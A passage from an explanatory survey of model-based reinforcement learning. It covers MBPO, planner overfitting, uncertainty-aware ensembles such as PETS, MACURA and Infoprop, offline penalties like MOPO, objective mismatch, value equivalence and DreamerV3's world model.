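4. Update the policy with SAC, using mostly the generated transitions. MBPO makes 20 to 40 updates per real step, whereas SAC normally makes one.

Earlier methods often started their rollouts at the beginning of the task, so they needed long rollouts to reach the later parts, and researchers often shortened tasks to make this feasible. MBPO starts its rollouts from stored states that cover the whole task, so it can train on any part of a 1,000-step task with short rollouts.

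In 2019, MBPO scored as high on the simulated four-legged ant after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned the walker task in 40 minutes of simulated time and the hopper task in 14. Its final scores were close to those of the best model-free methods, which earlier model-based methods had often failed to match.

Janner and colleagues also changed parts of the algorithm on the hopper to find out what mattered:

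- **No model.** SAC with as many updates per step as MBPO, but only real data, learned slightly faster than normal SAC and far more slowly than MBPO. The gain therefore didn't come from extra training alone.
- **Rollout length.** Lengthening the rollouts from one step to 15 during training worked best, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were reasonably accurate but gave worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.
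- **Value estimates.** Another use of the model is to improve the value estimates for real transitions without adding generated ones. This helped SAC too, and again one step of prediction did surprisingly well.

They also checked whether the policy exploited errors in the model. On the hopper, the policy's return in the model closely tracked its real return, and in the other environments the model tended to underestimate returns. Short rollouts seem to give a policy little opportunity to exploit model errors, though the ensemble also helps prevent this.

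### Why MBPO failed on other tasks

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that MBPO did no better than a random policy on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks. Long rollouts can't explain this, because their version of MBPO used only one-step rollouts. When they increased the share of model-generated data in each training batch on two of these tasks, scores fell. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share severely lowered scores.

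Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced the failures to two choices in how MBPO trains its model. The networks predict the next state and the reward together and minimise one combined error. In the humanoid task, the two were on such different scales that training neglected the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, and the model predicted rewards near zero. Because generated transitions made up 95% of each batch, the estimated values collapsed and gave the policy no useful signal. This is the reverse of model exploitation, because the model underestimated the reward for good behaviour.

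The other choice was to predict the change in the state, which had worked well for Nagabandi and colleagues. On the humanoid, this gave predictions with much higher variance than predicting the next state directly.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil put all the targets on the same scale and switched to predicting the next state. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had failed, and it kept its good results on the older Gym tasks. Neither change was enough alone. Doubling the width of the networks raised scores further on some tasks. Two methods based on MBPO that reject or penalise uncertain predictions also failed on the humanoid task until they were given the same changes.

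The repair needed no additional real steps, so a shortage of data had not caused MBPO's failure in these five tasks. The other two tasks involve a hopping robot with a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot lands. Removing the sensor let the repaired MBPO match SAC at standing but not at hopping.

### Planner overfitting

A planner can also overfit when it has an exact method for finding the best policy in the model. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this in finite tables like those described earlier, with n samples of each state-action pair. They showed that planning with a lower discount factor than the true one can give a better policy. If γₑ is the true discount factor and γ the one used for planning, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

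r_max × (γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2r_max/(1 − γ)²) × √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted, and it disappears when γ = γₑ. The second is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ, partly because |Π| grows.

|Π| is the number of policies that could be the best one under some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so there is just one such policy (barring ties). As γ approaches 1, there are at least |A| to the power |S| − 2. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A far-sighted planner thus has many more policies to choose from, and with little data it is more likely to choose one that only looks good. The same thing happens when a model has too many parameters for its training data, except that here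 the discount factor sets the capacity.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. The agents had between five and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best discount factor for planning averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Even 0.65 means looking only about three steps ahead, compared with 100 for the true factor. An agent can choose the factor by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and checking the policy in a model fitted to the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every data size and needed no new experience.

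Lowering the discount factor amounts to distrusting every transition in the model equally, whether the agent has tried it once or 1,000 times. Planning with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.99 gives the same policy as keeping 0.99 and assuming that every transition has about a 50% chance of ending the run with no further reward.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried two other remedies, one of which was to plan as though the agent would sometimes act at random. This makes it harder to build a plan around a precise error in the model. On the same kind of random problems, it worked much like lowering the discount factor, and the best amount of randomness fell as the amount of data grew.

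Another way to limit the harm from prediction errors is to use a smaller policy network. In one experiment, a model of *Lunar Lander*, a game of landing a spacecraft gently, was trained on 40,000 recorded episodes of 200 steps. Policies with between one and 2,000 hidden units were then optimised inside the model. Larger policies kept scoring better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they scored worse in the real game. The model had only two layers of 32 units, which is small for that much data, so its errors probably didn't come from overfitting. A large policy can therefore exploit errors even in a model that hasn't overfitted, and making the model smaller to suit the data would not prevent this.

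Planning with a lower discount factor can reduce the harm from model errors, but *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that the benefit depends on how evenly the data cover the environment and how quickly the starting state stops affecting later states. In some settings, the effect is negative. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares discounting and random actions with a Dirichlet prior, which adds a few imaginary observations to the transition counts. These strongly affect the estimates for an action tried once in a given state but barely change those for one tried 1,000 times. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varies the planning horizon from state to state. The agent learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the error is small.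 This made learning more efficient than with the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

### Familiar states in new combinations

Much larger models have the same weakness where training data is scarce. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 427 hours of video from simulated robots and games. Its rollouts looked realistic even when they were wrong. Given a maze it had never seen, the model could put the player in the right place but draw the walls of a different maze. In *Pong*, the ball could reappear in play after a point. Sometimes the model largely ignored the player's actions and continued the video in a plausible way.

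The model's prediction errors were concentrated in rarely visited states, and signals such as disagreement between repeated predictions could detect them. Hansen and Wang reduced these errors by sampling all tasks equally often during training, which the tasks with the longest recordings had previously dominated. They could also adapt the model to an unfamiliar environment using 50 real runs, chosen because the model's estimated prediction error on them was high.

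Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, made the test more exact by using only states and actions that were individually familiar. In one training task, an expert pushes a block to a target, so the agent moves towards the block whenever it is far away. In the matching test task, the agent has to avoid the block. The training data include both the positions and the movements, but the agent rarely moves away from the block in them. The benchmark contains eight such variants of four tasks.

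Models from several families did badly on these variants. Some errors came from misreading unfamiliar images, so Nam and colleagues also trained models that received the true positions of everything instead of images. These models planned as well as before or better in tasks that only required moving through free space. Planning got worse in every task that required touching or moving an object, and prediction error in these tasks often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

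An expert's data can make the action redundant for prediction. If the expert always moves towards the block from a certain position, a model can predict the next state from the position alone. To check for this, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, changed the action and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. A planner that compares actions in such a region gets nearly the same prediction for each.

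Nam and colleagues also found that a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better planning. In a task where an agent moves between two rooms, the models that learned from images predicted the new routes more accurately than the original routes but planned the new routes less well. All the training data came from experts pursuing one goal, which is a harsh condition. An agent that keeps collecting its own data can fill some of the gaps, although that data tends to concentrate on what its current policy does.

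### Economies off their usual path

The clearest comparison between simple and flexible models outside their training data comes from economics. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) used dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are systems of equations that central banks and economists use to simulate an economy. Because the equations are known, they can generate data for events that an economy has never experienced. Xu trained several kinds of network to predict the next state of a simulated economy from its current state and the next shock, such as a change in productivity. The training data contained ordinary shocks under one government policy.

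On new data of the same kind as their training data, the learned models were accurate, with errors of about 0.004 to 0.08 on a scale where 1 is a variable's usual spread. Xu also tested them on shocks five times as large, and on a policy of higher and more persistent government spending. The table shows the errors in the simplest economy, which has 11 variables. "Wide" training used the same number of samples but included large shocks and a range of policies.

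| Model | Large shocks | Large shocks, wide training | New policy | New policy, wide training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Simple feedforward network | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 3.44 | 1.40 | 2.78 | 0.11 |
| Transformer | 3.82 | 1.50 | 2.91 | 0.30 |

The transformer's error on large shocks was 15 times that of the linear model. Xu concludes that the more flexible a model is, the worse it does off the observed path. But Xu compared different kinds of network rather than different sizes of one kind, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capacity from that of design. The simple feedforward network, which is also flexible, did almost as well as the linear model here and better in some other economies.

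The linear model's advantage also varied. In an economy where a central bank sets interest rates, the linear model's error on large shocks was 1.97, compared with 4.33 for the transformer and 1.60 for the feedforward network. Under the new policy, that economy stayed within a narrower range than before, so all the models predicted it fairly well, with errors of about 0.2. In a 230-variable model of the euro area, the transformer's error on large shocks was 3.53 and the linear model's was 0.33, but Xu had generated the data from a linear approximation, which favours a linear model.

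Wide training roughly halved the flexible models' error on large shocks in most of the economies. In the 11-variable economy, it cut the error under the new policy by at least a factor of nine for all four models in the table. But the linear model got worse on large shocks because it had to fit a wider range of behaviour with a straight line. The new policy lay within the range of policies in the wide training data, so the improvement came from having seen similar cases, not from better extrapolation.

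## Ensembles that measure what the model does not know

A planner can exploit a model's mistakes partly because an ordinary network's prediction looks the same whether the network has trained on a thousand similar states or none. One remedy is to keep the large network and pair each prediction with an estimate of how wrong it might be. Most commonly, a designer trains several networks on slightly different samples of the data and treats disagreement between them as a sign that data are missing.

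### Noise and missing data

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different responses from a planner. If a robot has a worn gear, the same motor command moves its leg by a slightly different amount each time, and the agent can't predict the next movement exactly even after 10,000 repetitions. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and the planner can only allow for it. If the robot has only walked on carpet and comes to a tiled floor, the agent can't predict how far its feet will slip, but it could learn this from a few steps on the tiles. This uncertainty is epistemic, so the planner can avoid the tiles or collect data there.

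A single network can learn the aleatoric part if it outputs a bell curve for each state variable, with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of one number. For each recorded transition and each variable, training then minimises

(s′ − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

Apart from constants, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the observed outcome. The first term penalizes errors, more heavily when the variance is small. The second term increases with the variance, which keeps the network from lowering its loss by predicting a huge one. If the predictions typically miss by 0.1, a variance of 0.01 gives a loss of 1 − 4.6 = −3.6. A variance of 0.0001 gives 100 − 9.2 = 90.8, and a variance of 1 gives 0.01. Training therefore pushes the variance towards the typical squared error.

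This loss uses only recorded transitions, so training doesn't control the predicted variance at states far from the data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) found that the variance there sometimes collapsed to zero and sometimes exploded. A Gaussian process avoids this because its variance rises to a fixed level away from the data. Chua and colleagues limited the network's variance to the range it covered on the training data. This prevents extreme values, but it doesn't make the variance rise far from the data.

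A large network can also be overconfident about its training data. If it fits every recorded transition exactly, it can keep lowering the loss by shrinking its predicted variance towards zero.

### Five networks on resampled data

To capture epistemic uncertainty, Chua and colleagues trained five networks, each on its own bootstrap sample. A sample consists of N random draws, with replacement, from the N recorded transitions, so it contains about 63% of the distinct transitions, some of them more than once.

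All five networks learn nearly the same function where data are plentiful, but they can differ where data are scarce because too few points constrain them. Chua and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with a wide gap in the middle of the data. The networks agreed near the points and tended to disagree far from them.

The total variance of the ensemble's prediction is the average of the five variances plus the variance of the five means. The average reflects noise, and the variance of the means reflects missing data. For example, suppose five networks predict a robot's speed after the next step, each with a noise variance of 0.01:

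- In a familiar state, their means are 1.00, 1.01, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.00. The variance of the means is 0.00004, so almost all the uncertainty is noise.
- In an unfamiliar state, their means are 0.2, 0.9, 1.5, −0.4 and 1.1. The variance of the means is 0.46, which is 46 times the noise.

### How PETS plans

Chua and colleagues built a planner around this model and called it PETS, for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. It works as follows:

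1. Run one trial with random actions and store the transitions.
2. Train the five networks on bootstrap samples of everything stored so far. Each network predicts the change in the state.
3. From the current state, draw a set of candidate action sequences. For each candidate, make 20 copies of the current state, called particles. Move each particle forward by repeatedly drawing a next state from the bell curve of one of the five networks.
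4. Score each candidate by its total reward, averaged over the particles. Draw new candidates close to the best-scoring ones and repeat. This search is the cross-entropy method.
5. Execute only the first action of the best sequence, observe the real next state, and plan again from there.
6. When the trial ends, return to the second step with the new data.

A particle can switch to a random network at every step or keep the same one for the whole plan. Keeping the same one fits the assumption that the real dynamics don't change. It also makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because particles that share a network spread out due to noise, while the averages for different networks move apart due to missing data.

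PETS protects against model errors by averaging each plan's score over five networks, without an explicit penalty for uncertainty. A plan that looks good in only one network scores badly in the other four, which lowers its average. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans that were all worth 10, the highest-scoring plan appeared to be worth 13.2 when the model's errors had a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five networks with independent errors cuts the standard deviation to 0.45, and the highest-scoring plan then appears to be worth about 11.4.

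The search takes a lot of computation. In one test on the half-cheetah, Chua and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method for five rounds of 500 candidates, and it did much better than drawing 2,500 candidates at random. With 20 particles and plans of, say, 30 steps, that search would take 1.5 million predictions for every real action, compared with 20,000 for Nagabandi and colleagues' planner.

### Results on four tasks

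The four tasks were cart-pole swing-up, reaching and pushing with a seven-jointed robot arm, and running with the half-cheetah. On each, PETS matched PPO's final performance within 100 trials, or at most 100,000 steps. On the half-cheetah, it needed 1/8 as many samples as SAC and 1/125 as many as PPO. The learning curves plot the best reward so far in each run, averaged over ten runs, so they don't show whether performance later dropped.

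On the half-cheetah, each network had three layers of 250 units, or roughly 140,000 parameters. The five networks together had about 700,000, at least seven for every training transition. A linear model could not control the half-cheetah.

A planner based on a Gaussian process did slightly better than PETS on the cart-pole, but it was too slow for Chua and colleagues to run on the other tasks.

They also compared four kinds of model, which ranked as follows:

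| Rank | Model | Captures noise | Captures missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five networks that output bell curves | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | One network that outputs a bell curve | Yes | No |
| 3 | Five networks that output single numbers | No | Yes |
| 4 | One network that outputs a single number | No | No |

The full ensemble was the best except on the cart-pole. The choice of model mattered more than how the planner carried uncertainty forward, and using particles gave only a small improvement over following the average prediction.

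### Less overfitting or better averaging?

The ranking shows that large networks can learn these tasks from little data, and that a plain network doesn't make full use of that data. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from less overfitting, because Chua and colleagues compared the four models by reward rather than by error on held-out data, and did not vary network size along with model type.

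Two of the results also fit poorly with the idea that missing data was the main problem. If it had been, five ordinary networks should have beaten a single network that predicts a bell curve, but they ranked below it. The bell curve helped even though the simulators are deterministic and had no real noise for it to capture. This may be because the loss divides each squared error by the variance, so transitions that are hard to predict, such as a foot strike, have less influence on the rest of the fit.

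Following the average prediction worked almost as well as using particles. Averaging several networks reduces the variance part of the error whether or not the planner uses their disagreement. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from more accurate predictions rather than from the measure of uncertainty. Later methods test that measure more directly by using it to decide when to stop a rollout or how much to trust a reward.

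### Stopping a rollout when the networks disagree

MBPO, the method that trains a policy on short rollouts from recorded states, also uses an ensemble but sets rollout length by a fixed schedule. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, pointed out that a model can be accurate in one region and poor in another at the same stage of training. Their method, MACURA, ends each rollout when the disagreement between the networks passes a threshold, or after ten steps. MACURA updates the threshold in each round of rollouts by taking the 95th percentile of the first-step disagreements, averaging it with those of all earlier rounds, and multiplying the average by a factor that the designer chooses.

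MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on simulated robots, especially the ant and the humanoid, and often ended with higher scores than SAC. Part of the improvement came from exploration, because MACURA added random noise to the actions it took in the environment, while MBPO in the main comparison did not. Without the noise, MACURA did substantially worse on the humanoid.

A loose threshold let the policy exploit the model, as expected, but a very strict one also made learning unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that a strict threshold leaves only a narrow range of imagined data, and that the value networks overfit to it.

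If a rollout picks a random network at every step, the disagreement between networks enters the rollout as though it were noise in the environment, and stopping early doesn't correct this. Suppose a quantity drifts at random with a variance of 0.01 per step, and the networks' disagreement adds another 0.01 of variance per step. After 100 steps the real standard deviation is 1.0, but in the rollouts it is about 1.4.

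*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop, a method for removing the extra spread. Infoprop first combines the five predictions into one estimate of the real distribution. It then draws a sample from the ensemble and moves it towards the mean of that estimate, in proportion to the share of the variance that comes from disagreement between the models. In the example that share is half, so the sample moves halfway, which cuts its variance from 0.02 to 0.005. Infoprop then adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.005, which brings the total to the correct 0.01.

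The amount of fresh noise also measures how much information the rollout has lost, and Infoprop adds none if the networks agree. Infoprop tracks this loss and stops the rollout when the loss at a single step or the running total exceeds a limit. On the hopper, this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real distribution, whereas MBPO's 11-step rollouts had already spread widely. Infoprop matched or beat MACURA on several tasks but was unstable on the humanoid. On the ant, its rollouts became shorter during training, which the researchers link to the model overfitting its earliest data.

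In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) also used Infoprop on hardware, training a small one-wheeled robot to race. After 11 minutes of real movement, its policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model.

Planning also needs a safeguard against model errors. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a planning stage to a trained MBPO policy and stops a rollout when the predictions of any two networks differ too much. Without this cutoff, planning gave worse results than the policy alone.

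Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, used disagreement while training the model itself. Their model of the ANYmal D robot learns by predicting several steps ahead from its own outputs, and stops when its five prediction heads disagree too much. The number of steps grows as the model improves. The table compares this with two fixed lengths, where error is on a scale on which 1 is a variable's usual spread:

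| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 100% |
| 8 steps after a warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 34% |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 28% |

A short fixed length saves nearly as much computation, so the adaptive method's advantage is in long forecasts. All three models had the same 6 million transitions to learn from, so the savings are in computing time, not real steps.

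### Penalising unfamiliar states

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more, so it can't discover and correct errors in its model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to this setting by subtracting a penalty from every imagined reward:

penalised reward = r − λ × u(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their argument for it has three steps:

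1. The gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return is the sum, over the states and actions it visits in the model, of the error in the expected value of the next state.
2. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ). Each error is therefore at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and true next states.
3. If u is at least as large as that distance everywhere, and λ = γ × r_max/(1 − γ), then the penalised return in the model can't exceed the real return. Improving the penalised return therefore raises a guaranteed minimum.

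With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, nearly all of the maximum reward. In practice, designers tune λ instead. No formula guarantees that u is large enough, either. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO originally used the largest variance that any of its networks predicted. This variance mainly measures noise, and Chua and colleagues found it unreliable far from the data. Later versions use the disagreement between networks.

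Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) varied the strength of the penalty on ANYmal D in *Offline Robotic World Model*. In long rollouts, disagreement among their model's five prediction heads rose with the model's actual error. With a weak penalty (λ ≤ 0.5), policies earned high rewards in the model, but in the evaluation the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With a strong penalty (λ ≥ 2), the policies became too cautious. An intermediate value worked best. The team also trained a policy entirely from recordings and ran it on a real robot.

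On the standard offline benchmarks, penalties seem to work for some reason other than preventing model exploitation, even though these failures look like exploitation. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which should have helped if exploitation were the cause. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the score fell from 87.7 to 7.2 on one walker dataset and from 112.6 to 6.1 on one hopper dataset. Most half-cheetah scores changed little.

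This happens because the rollouts are short. Value learning updates a state's estimated value using the estimate for the next state. Some states are so far from the recorded data that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. The agent uses the estimates for these states as targets but never trains them, so they can be arbitrarily wrong, and the policy learns to seek the states whose values are most overestimated. An uncertainty penalty happens to discourage this, because the model tends to be uncertain about such states. With a perfect model there is no uncertainty to penalize, and learning collapses. Sims and colleagues solved the problem by training an ensemble of value networks and using the lowest estimate, which worked with both the learned model and the true simulator.

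High scores for penalised methods are therefore weak evidence that the ensemble was correcting model errors. Sims and colleagues note that the models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so the penalty may be more useful for its stated purpose in harder environments.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

A penalty also discourages actions that are good but rare in the recordings. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The recordings cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. An ensemble trained on them disagrees about ten times as much about the other machine, so an agent with a strong penalty never tries it. This is the right choice if the other machine is worse, but the agent wins less than it could if that machine is better. An agent without a penalty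 can try the other machine briefly and then settle on whichever is better.

NEUBAY trains 100 networks, uses one of them for each rollout, and stops the rollout only when the networks' disagreement exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the recordings. Rollouts often ran for 64 to 512 steps. In longer rollouts, the estimated value depends more on predicted rewards and less on untrained values at the end. With a stricter threshold, the average score on 12 walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the agent greatly overestimated values.

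Adding a small penalty made no difference on average, and a large one lowered the score to 57.4. But on one hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalised method from earlier work averaged 83.6, slightly above NEUBAY, so neither approach is clearly better. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common on these benchmarks. The reported amount of data does not include the real steps used in those tests.

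### When all the networks are wrong together

Disagreement between the networks can reveal only the errors that differ from one network to another. Five linear models of the walker would make nearly the same wrong prediction about what happens when a foot lands. The networks can also all lack the same input. If a robot sometimes carries a load but its recorded state doesn't include the load's weight, every network will learn roughly the same average over the loads.

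The methods that rely on disagreement assume that this problem does not arise. MACURA assumes that each network has enough capacity to represent the dynamics, and Infoprop assumes that the ensemble's average error is negligible wherever it uses the model. This remedy therefore depends on the same high capacity that makes it necessary. Shrinking the networks to suit a small dataset could make them agree more while predicting worse.

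Larger ensembles help to some extent. NEUBAY's average score was 65.9 with five networks, 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also trains a pool of 100 networks and draws a smaller ensemble from it. But extra networks can't average out an error that all of them share. In the example of 1,000 equal plans, suppose that half of each network's error variance is shared. The plan that looks best then appears to be worth about 12.5 with five networks, and no less than about 12.3 however many are added, although its true worth is 10.

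### Cost and very large models

Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. This matters little for networks of a few hundred thousand parameters, since a graphics processor can train and run many of them in parallel. Li and colleagues reduced the computation by giving their robot model one shared recurrent network and five small prediction heads. But if the shared network discards something important, none of the heads can recover it, and their agreement may be misleading.

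Monte Carlo dropout, another method that takes little compute, runs a single network several times, switching off a random part of it each time. Zymla and colleagues tried it with ten passes, but it gave a useful signal for adjusting rollout length only when they switched off units with a probability of 80%, so they preferred the ensemble.

In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) consider ensembles generally impractical for video models with billions of parameters. They instead trained a small additional network that predicts, from the video model's internal features, the probability that the error in each small patch of a generated frame is below a chosen limit. On recordings of robot arms, the probabilities matched how often the patches were accurate, and on a real arm they helped to detect unfamiliar conditions. However, like the variance output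 of a single network, the additional network learns only from recorded cases, so its training does not guarantee sensible predictions far from them. It also gives a single probability of error, which does not separate noise from missing data.

*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty and estimates the epistemic part by generating several videos. This avoids training several models but adds computation to every prediction, which is a serious drawback for an agent that needs thousands of rollouts.

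## Predicting a compressed state instead of the full observation

A dynamics model can predict a latent state, a compressed summary of the camera image, instead of every pixel. This makes the prediction task smaller, so the model may need less capacity or less data. Choosing what information the latent state must keep is difficult.

### A television in the corridor

Suppose a ceiling camera films a robot on its way along a corridor to a charging station. Each image has 64 by 64 black or white pixels, or 4,096 in all. The robot covers 4 of them, and a television on the wall covers 1,024, about half of which are white at any moment. The television affects neither the robot nor the reward. Two models predict the next image after the robot moves:

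- Model A gets the television exactly right but leaves the robot where it was. It gets 8 pixels wrong, the 4 that the robot left and the 4 that it now covers.
- Model B gets the robot right and guesses the television's pixels at random. It gets about 512 pixels wrong.

Model A makes 64 times fewer errors, but it predicts that no action ever moves the robot, so a planner can't use it. Model B is as good for planning as a perfect model.

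Suppose the robot is one cell from the station. The station has a value of 10 and the robot's current cell has a value of 8. A step forward works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot in place, so the average value of the next state is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. The television splits each of these two outcomes into many, one for each pattern it might show. The pattern doesn't affect the value, and the probabilities of the patterns add up to 1, so the average stays at 9.6 whatever the model predicts for the television.

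A model can therefore leave out the television without making control worse, and may need less data as a result. If the television shows 50 patterns, a table with a separate state for every combination of position and pattern has 50 times as many states as a table of positions, and the sample bound for the plug-in method grows by the same factor.

### Lower prediction error, worse control

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. The model is trained to make accurate one-step predictions, but the agent needs a high reward, and improving one does not guarantee improving the other.

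They tested this with PETS, the ensemble planner described earlier, on two simulated tasks. They trained 1,000 models of the cart-pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah. For each model they measured the likelihood, or how probable the model made a set of test transitions, and the average reward the planner earned with that model over ten trials. When the test transitions came from an expert controller, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward, though with a lot of scatter. When the transitions covered the whole state space, there was no clear trend.

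Kim's Atari results are compatible with this. In all four games tested, the network size with the lower validation loss was the better one. Kim's held-out data came mostly from a near-expert policy, and expert data is the case where Lambert and colleagues also saw a relationship.

The mismatch also appeared during training. On cart-pole data that covered the whole state space, the reward peaked and then declined, while the validation error was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the data. Early stopping based on validation error would have ended training too late.

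In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same except for a spike at one time step. This shows that accurate models can be bad for control, but not that ordinary training often produces such models, since the researchers deliberately searched for one.

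They proposed giving transitions more weight in training the closer those transitions are to an expert's path. With small datasets, PETS then learned the cart-pole task better. But a model trained only on points very near that path did worse, because the planner's small deviations took it to states missing from the training data. The method also needs the expert's path in advance, which an agent learning a new task doesn't have. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed later remedies and concluded that the best way to learn the model was still an open question.

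### What a model may leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined exactly what a model needs to preserve. Many planning methods start with a rough value estimate v and improve it by repeating the Bellman update for a policy π:

new v(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ × v(s′)]

The average is over the actions a that π might choose and the next states s′ that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. In the corridor, a model that mispredicts the television is value equivalent to the real environment for every function that depends only on the robot's position.

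Each added policy or function can rule out more models. Including every possible policy and function leaves only the true model, but a planner needs far less than that. A model that gives the right update for several functions also gives it for any weighted sum of them, and one policy per action is enough to cover all policies.

An environment with 100 states and four actions has a transition table with 40,000 entries. If the agent estimates values as a weighted sum of ten features, a model has to satisfy only 10 × 4 × 100 = 4,000 equations, one for each combination of feature, action and state. Any model that satisfies them and gets the rewards right is as useful to this agent as the true one.

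Ordinary training can miss such a model even when the network is able to represent it. Maximum likelihood, the standard objective, fits all transitions as well as possible overall, so it may sacrifice accuracy that matters for accuracy that doesn't. Grimm and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with value equivalence by training models of limited capacity on data from random actions in three small tasks: navigating four rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and in the first two tasks the advantage was largest for the smallest models, which suggests that a network with spare capacity has less to gain. The capacity a task requires thus depends on what the model is trained to predict, which further weakens the survey's second premise.

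MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, works roughly this way. Its model predicts rewards, values and promising actions, but not the next board or image.

The drawback of a purely value-equivalent model is that the reward has to supply the training signal. Until the robot finds the charging station, every recorded reward is zero, so a model that merges all positions into a single state fits the rewards perfectly but is useless for finding the station. One advantage of learning dynamics is that each transition provides many targets, and a purely value-equivalent model doesn't use most of them.

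A model that suits one task may also fail at the next. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes ignoring whatever is unrelated to the task as a strength, but if a robot's owner starts rewarding it for switching off the television, a model that ignored televisions has to learn about them from scratch. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes a similar point that fitting only the current policy's data is tolerable for a single task but a problem when the environment changes.

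### The world model in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 compresses the image but also requires that the compressed state be good enough to redraw it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced it, and a revised account appeared in *Nature* as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). The agent has three parts: a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates values. At each time step t, the world model does the following:

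1. The sequence model updates its memory, hₜ, from the previous memory, the previous latent state and the previous action.
2. The dynamics predictor uses hₜ alone to predict the new latent state, without the new image.
3. The encoder reads the new image together with hₜ and produces the actual latent state, zₜ.
4. From hₜ and zₜ, other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the image.

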